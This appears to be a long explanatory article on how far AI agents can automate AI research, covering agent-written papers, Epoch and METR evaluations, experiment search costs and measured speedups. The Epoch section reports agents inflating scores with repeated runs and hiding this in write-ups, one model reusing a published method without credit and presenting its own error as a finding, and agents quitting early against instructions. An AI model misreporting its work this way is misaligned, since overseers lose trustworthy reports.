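| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, found and fixed a fault that kept crashing four rented GPU machines, and collected reviews by email. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their co-authors before the runs, and nine of the eleven who answered this question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. This happened only once, with a bug in OpenClaw that people had to patch.

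The literature reviews also impressed the graders, who noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas run produced a minor finding that interested them. Training a model narrowly on harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but in this run, training it only on the style of such answers did not. The projects went wrong later, when the first experiments failed.

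#### From a good hypothesis to a rejected paper

The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets, either hand-picked or artificially generated, and treated the results as conclusive. In the detector project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, compared this to the fallacy of "proof by example".

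The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and reduced their claims instead of redesigning a weak experiment or finding a new angle on the question. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was narrower and less interesting. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, though some of their co-authors see it as faulty reasoning or as fixation on an early idea.

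The agents could also have started again. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a seventh, though it had more than 100 hours left. Either agent could have launched a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The set-up may have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed.

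Over several days, the agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses partly to compaction, in which the system shortens the record of earlier work so that it fits in the model's input.

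#### The unspent budget

The remaining failure was that the agents didn't use all the resources they had. The personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the detector agent about 40%, so each left well over $1,500 unspent. They could check their spending at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

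This matters for any claim about test-time scaling in open-ended research. In a kernel search, a program makes the model produce 25,600 attempts, so the search uses the whole budget the researcher sets. An agent running its own project also controls when to stop, so giving it $30,000 instead of $3,000 might change nothing. A chart of quality against the budget offered would then be flat, even if using more computing would improve the results.

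Forcing the agent to continue solves only part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Whenever the agent stopped with money and time left, a loop obtained a new review of the paper and restarted the agent. This time the agent spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had little left for a convincing experiment by the time it began to scale up a candidate solution. It wrote the paper with the last few hundred dollars.

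Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much work gets done in a few hours. An agent can revise a paper a hundred times in an afternoon, far more than a person can, but it may stop early because it doesn't take this into account. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, the test of post-training, and the organisers had to prompt it to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up.

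Spending the rest of the money in the same way probably would not have saved either paper, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not to their number. Longer thinking at each step, which is one form of test-time scaling, did improve the work. In pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days. Extra running time mostly produced more revisions of the same idea.

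A team could also spend the leftover money on several independent attempts at the whole project and keep the best. This is Best-of-N with papers as candidates, so it needs a verifier that can recognise a good paper. The agents' reviewing subagent was right to reject every draft, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI paper to test it on, so its record doesn't show whether it can recognise one. The most lenient of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

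### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two projects can't establish a success rate. If agents succeeded at half of all such projects, they would still fail at both a quarter of the time, and at 95% confidence the result rules out only success rates above 78%. The logs are stronger evidence, because the same mistakes appeared in both main runs and in the earlier pilots. But both questions called for original ideas, so agents might do better on incremental research.

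The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this isn't ideal, but answer that the papers were unambiguously poor. They released the reviews, as well as the agent's paper and logs for the question whose original paper is now public, so that other experts can judge. The AI reviews support their answer to some extent, since they contained many of the same criticisms and the AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend. A bias against AI might turn a weak accept into a weak reject, but it is less likely to explain a score of 1 out of 6.

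The software around the model is harder to rule out as a cause. The OpenClaw bug crashed the agent's session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personas run, and each restart lost some of the agent's accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because both runs failed in the same ways. However, the run with more restarts received the lower score, and two runs are too few to settle the question. The rerun in Codex is stronger evidence against this explanation, because a different model in different software repeated most of the failures, although it did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But the rerun covered only one of the two questions, and the team spent less effort on adapting Codex to the task.

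The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the runs, the team collected predictions from co-authors with a range of views. The median prediction was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so even within the group the rejections weren't considered certain.

Kirgis and colleagues concede that AI companies may not need agents that can run a whole project. If people choose the direction and judge the results, agents that reliably handle the engineering could still save them a great deal of work. The failures matter most for forecasts in which agents replace researchers altogether. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

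### Newer models on research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has also tested some of these models and their successors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 hadn't seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to take the project from the first idea to the final analysis. Success depended on a measured gain in performance, so a grader's taste mattered much less than in the shadow evaluations.

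On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the fact that Sol's technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. That result may understate what the model can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

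Both agents exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. The logs show that both had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues had found that the agents abandoned attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The task may explain the difference, since Epoch asked for a higher score and repeating runs is an easy way to get one.

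Access to the SDPO paper does not seem to be enough for an agent to match its result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released while the study was under way, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. An agent may therefore be able to get every program running and still fail to make a method work as well as its inventors did.

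Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

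The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs ended before the model under test could answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it, so an error like this takes up people's time even when the rest of the work is good.

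The next round, in November 2026, covered six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgment.

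Also in November, three computer scientists credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind their spanning-tree algorithm. That success is compatible with Epoch's results, because the spanning-tree problem was stated exactly and experts could check the proof line by line. In Epoch's research tasks, the model had to work out for itself which findings mattered and whether its experiment measured what it was supposed to.

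The gap may be closing quickly. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Epoch has also removed basic chart-making from the test based on its staff's work, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

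## Can search work when each experiment is expensive?

Timing a kernel takes very little computing, but to test a new way of training a language model, someone has to train one. The number of candidates a team can try is

budget / (cost of generating a candidate + cost of testing it)

A TTT-Discover run generates 25,600 candidates for $500, or about 2 cents each. If each test were a $1,000 training run, testing them all would cost $25.6 million. A team with $1 million could test only about 1,000 of them.

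Cheaper candidates hardly help at that price, since even free ones would save only 2 cents in every $1,000. It makes more sense to spend more on reasoning before each test. Spending $100 on reasoning per candidate would reduce the number tested from 1,000 to 909. If scores follow a normal distribution, this lowers the expected best score by only 0.03 standard deviations, so the reasoning is worthwhile if it improves the average candidate by more than that.

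### Proxy experiments

Researchers usually cut the cost of testing with proxy experiments, which are small, cheap experiments that predict the results of large ones. In Autoresearch, Karpathy's program for improving training code, runs typically lasted five minutes on one GPU, according to VentureBeat. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). At those prices, a five-minute run costs 13 to 25 cents, and all 700 of Karpathy's runs would have cost at most $175 if each lasted five minutes.

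A gain in a five-minute run may not survive in a run that lasts for weeks. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to training runs of different sizes. A common form is

L = E + A/M^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's error in predicting text, M is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large M and D became, and the other constants come from the fit. If a team increases M and D together as its computing C grows, the formula simplifies to roughly

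L = E + K/C^b

A new training method that only lowers K cuts the removable error, L − E, by the same percentage at every scale. If it changes b, its advantage grows or shrinks with scale. Here are three made-up methods, with the computing of the proxy experiment set to 1:

| Method | K | b | Removable error at C = 1 | At C = 100 | At C = 10,000 | At C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current recipe | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.251 |
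| Steady gain | 0.98 | 0.100 | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.246 |
| Fading gain | 0.96 | 0.095 | 0.960 | 0.620 | 0.400 | 0.258 |
| Growing gain | 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.010 | 0.623 | 0.384 | 0.237 |

A team that ran only the smallest experiment would choose the fading method and discard the growing one, which is the best of the four at full scale. Proxy experiments at several sizes would reveal the problem, because the fading method's lead over the current recipe shrinks from 4.0% at C = 1 to 2.9% at C = 10 and 1.8% at C = 100. The lead disappears at about C = 3,500.

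A gain found on a weaker model can hold, disappear or grow on a stronger one. The changes that Karpathy's agent found carried over from a small model to a larger one. The weak-supervision method that Anthropic's agents developed on small Qwen models gave no gain on a production Claude model. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain that grew. It trained models to predict which of two research ideas would work better, which raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 45.0% to 53.7% and GPT-4.1's from 51.9% to 77%. A test on GPT-3.5-turbo alone would have shown about a third of the gain seen on GPT-4.1. Scale may not be the whole reason, because GPT-4.1 also knew about more recent research. These examples show that tests on weaker models can overstate or understate a gain, but there are too few cases to say how often they do.

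A proxy is more reliable if the small run has the same limits as the large one. A change that makes a model learn quickly at first will look good in a five-minute run even if it gives a worse result after a month. The team also needs to tune the current recipe separately at each size, or a new method may look better only because it compensates for the recipe's bad settings. The score must also be able to reflect differences between methods. If small models fail every problem on a difficult maths test, no training method will appear to help.

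### Lucky winners

Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different results, because the model's starting weights and the order of its data are random. Suppose an agent tests 700 changes that make no difference, and measured training time varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The best of the 700 will on average look 3.1 standard deviations better than the recipe's true average, an apparent gain of about 1.6%. If the agent tested that change again, the expected gain would be zero.

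Autoresearch keeps a change if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. With noisy scores, this rule will accept some useless changes. If every change is useless, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the next has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new record, and so on. The expected number of records is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements, far more than luck alone would produce under these assumptions. The 11% gain is also better evidence than any of the 700 scores, because it came from a separate test of the combined recipe on another model.

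Lucky record scores also block real improvements. If luck raised the record score by three standard deviations, a change that truly improves the score by one standard deviation has only about a 2% chance of beating the record.

The simplest remedy is to repeat runs, although the budget then covers fewer candidates. In the next example, the team can afford 700 runs. The true effects of the changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, and the noise in a single run is still 0.5%.

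| Runs per candidate | Candidates tested | Apparent gain of the winner | Its true gain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1.8% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 175 | 1.0% | 0.48% |
| 10 | 70 | 0.7% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 14 | 0.4% | 0.41% |

If each candidate is run only once, four-fifths of the winner's apparent gain is luck. Testing a tenth as many candidates ten times each takes the same number of runs and finds a better candidate. It is usually even more efficient to run every candidate once and repeat only the leaders, as the strongest agents did with borderline results in the NanoGPT speedrun. The team should then judge the leaders only on the new runs, because luck in the first run helped put them on the shortlist.

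Repeating runs won't expose a change that happens to suit the text used for scoring, because it will score well every time. One GitHub user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, the text that autoresearch uses for its scores. The remedy is to score the top changes on fresh text, and to do so rarely, because repeated use would spoil that text too.

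VentureBeat also quotes a user who doubted whether one overnight result was noticeable. After 126 experiments, the model's error had fallen 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text. Karpathy replied that the gains were real and substantial. For luck alone to explain that drop, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 1.1%. Running the starting recipe several times would show whether it is.

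### How good does a proxy have to be?

Noise and poor transfer both weaken the correlation between a candidate's proxy score and its full-scale result. If both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the candidate with the best proxy score out of N has an expected full-scale result of

ρ × (expected best of N)

in standard deviations above the mean. For 25,600 candidates, the expected best is about 4.1. At 25 cents each, the proxy experiments would cost $6,400. The table shows how many candidates a team would have to test directly, at $1,000 each, to do equally well.

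| Correlation, ρ | Expected full-scale result of the winner | Direct tests needed | Cost of the direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.3 | About 1,100 | $1.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | About 30 | $30,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | About 3 | $3,000 |

A good proxy is therefore very valuable, and a mediocre one still saves money. With a correlation of 0.2, the team would do better to skip the proxies and run three large experiments.

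In practice a team would combine the methods. It could generate 25,600 candidates for $500, run a proxy on each for $6,400, repeat the best 200 ten times for another $500, and give the top 20 a $1,000 test for $20,000. The total is $27,400, about a thousandth of the cost of giving every candidate the $1,000 test. The large tests help filter out false winners, but they can't recover a method like the one with the growing gain, which would probably have dropped out at the first proxy.

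### Predicting results without running the experiment

A model that could predict an experiment's result from a description of the idea would need less compute than even a five-minute run. Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers are bad at such predictions. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a model on experimental results instead of opinions. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled each pair with the method that won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers.

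The test set contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The system chose the winner 77% of the time. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%. That may understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

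Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs. Picking the most accurate expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%. But Wen and colleagues picked these experts using results from the same 45 pairs, so luck inflates this score, as it does for the best of 700 training runs.

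Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and it predicted which idea would do better on a given benchmark 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test was easier in one respect, because its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. When they trained the model to explain its choice, accuracy fell to 71.35%. Wen and colleagues saw a bigger drop, to 48%, when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning.

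Accuracy on pairs can be converted into the correlation in the earlier table. If a predictor is right with probability a on random pairs, and everything follows a normal distribution, then

ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2))

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. On unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI agent, Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41. Even at that correlation, the idea rated most promising out of 25,600 would do as well as the best of about 14 picked at random, which would cost about $14,000 to test.

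This is probably too optimistic for an agent tuning a training recipe. The pairs in both studies were mostly distinct methods, and Mule and colleagues left out pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.8 standard deviations of the leaderboard scores. An agent often has to choose between two versions of one recipe whose scores differ by half a percent. Prediction is more likely to be useful for choosing a broad approach, with proxy experiments to settle the details.

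### Who gets the chips?

Experiments already use much of AI companies' computing power. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
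| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments of various sizes, generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran. They are also shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

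This division affects how much computing an improvement to training saves. If final runs take 10% of research computing, an improvement that cuts their computing by 1% frees only 0.1% of the total. If it also cuts the computing used for experiments by 1%, the saving can be up to ten times as large.

Companies also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's research computing still grew, from $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it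 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Research agents now use a noticeable part of the computing that goes to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12% of its computing for AI research and development, while safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took at least half of the $8.9 billion, it cost more than $170 million a week, and the 12% used by AI-driven work would be about $20 million.

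An agent needs chips both to run its own model and to run its experiments. Suppose a team has 1,000 chips and uses 100 of them for its agents' reasoning, which leaves 900 for experiments. If the team doubles the number of agents, reasoning takes 200 chips and leaves 800. The team then has twice as many ideas but less than half as much computing to test each one. The extra agents are worth having only if they improve the choice or design of experiments enough to make up for the lost computing.

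The team could ask for more chips, and companies are adding them quickly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But taking chips away from customers would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, or more than $5 for each dollar of computing that served customers.

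## How much faster has AI research become so far?

A claim that AI has made research faster can refer to the length of task a model can do, the time it saves on a task, a researcher's total output, or the speed of AI progress. These numbers can be very different. Suppose a model can do half of all four-hour coding tasks, and researchers who use it finish their coding in half the time. If coding used to take up half their week, they now get through 1.33 times as much work, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. AI progress may speed up by even less, since it also depends on computing power.

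### The length of task a model can do

METR's time horizon for a model is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It indicates how hard those tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

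P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and k = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Success rates can vary a lot between tasks, even when they average 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

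*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes in December 2025, a figure METR's David Rein discussed on the podcast AXRP (2026). By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

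METR added much longer tasks for its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but still did worse when the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

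#### Criticisms and METR's replies

METR says its graph is not a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, though people often share it as one, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. The people METR times are new to the task, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knows a project well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

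A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. METR replies that the trend at an 80% success rate is very similar. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would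 have grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

The growth rate is also hard to interpret because a tenfold increase in task length is harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how well 26 AI systems performed on them. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fast growth at the short end is therefore weak evidence about growth at the long end.

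#### Horizons inside the companies

The largest discrepancy comes from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares with projections of METR's trend. After matching the models, Naam found that the projected horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of 12 minutes. Naam derived the projected horizons from a different index of AI capabilities, so they aren't direct measurements by METR.

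The 80% horizon of twelve minutes understates what OpenAI's agents can do. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon is therefore probably around two hours, ten times their 80% horizon. This gap suggests that the agents fail many short tasks for reasons other than length. The type of work mattered a lot, as they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

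Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But even a two-hour horizon is far below 27 hours, so METR's figure is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's ordinary work an agent can take over.

### The time AI saves on a task

A model that can do a task may still not save time, because someone has to write the instructions and check the result. In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI saves time for experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

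That result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since switched to much more capable coding agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR's update of February 2026 gives these results:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
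| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% reduction in time means working 1.22 times as fast. Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than measured. It calls the trial unreliable because AI's growing popularity changed who took part and which tasks they submitted.

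Some developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Leaving out a single task of that kind can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving is 10%. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, which limits the bias, but the most enthusiastic users of AI were the most likely to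 be missing.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, so it isn't clear how many hours to count for each.

In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* compared people using two different AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

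This gain is relative to Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.6 already saved time compared with working without AI, the total benefit of Fable 5 would be larger. However, the pilot covered only one task, and its measure, a script's running time, is easy to score automatically. The benefit could be smaller for choosing a research question or interpreting an odd result.

### A researcher's total output

AI companies publish impressive figures about their own staff, but many of these figures measure only how much AI the staff use. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. The median researcher uses about $600 worth of agents a day, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000 worth.

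OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. Three days of agent work also don't make a researcher four times as productive if much of that work goes into experiments that wouldn't otherwise have been worth running.

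#### From lines of code to research

Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, has reported an eightfold increase in code output. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the increase would mean for a researcher's total output. If code output rises by a factor M and coding used to take up a fraction β of the working time, a standard economic model gives

increase in total output = M^β

For M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.83, but this result depends heavily on both inputs. If coding took up only 30% of the time (β = 0.3), the factor would be 1.9. If half of the new code were padding, M would be 4 and output would double.

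The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments. If it can't, a researcher who spent half the time coding could at most double their output, even if coding became instant. Twice as much research would need only twice as much code, so most of an eightfold increase would be wasted. One commenter on the note similarly suggested that teams may test more product ideas but find good ones no more often. Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

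#### What staff say about themselves

In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, employees reported an average productivity gain of 4x from AI, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. By November, staff were informally reporting gains of about 12x with internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

A figure like 4x means little unless readers know what question people were asked. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks Anthropic to share the question's wording and how long people spent answering it. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

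In a METR survey published in May 2026, participants said that AI had made them a median of 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes three charts instead of one in the same time has worked three times as fast, but the two extra charts may add little value.

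Another problem is that some of the estimates rely on memory. The same participants later estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Both results could be right because the survey covered different people, but the trial also showed that developers' estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

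### The speed of AI progress

To tell whether AI itself is improving faster, researchers need to put models from different years on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI does this by combining many benchmark results. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also includes unreleased models. A high score doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks, as Hong's tests on Epoch's work showed.

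METR used the AECI for the most detailed outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic gave METR free model use but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which lists the main estimates:

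| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, under different choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's later rate was 1.9 times as high, equivalent to making nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

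Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that the company made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the old rate. One could argue this from the public models alone, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup have also risen, from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model.

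Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but that Anthropic conceded in a private version that the speed-up might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

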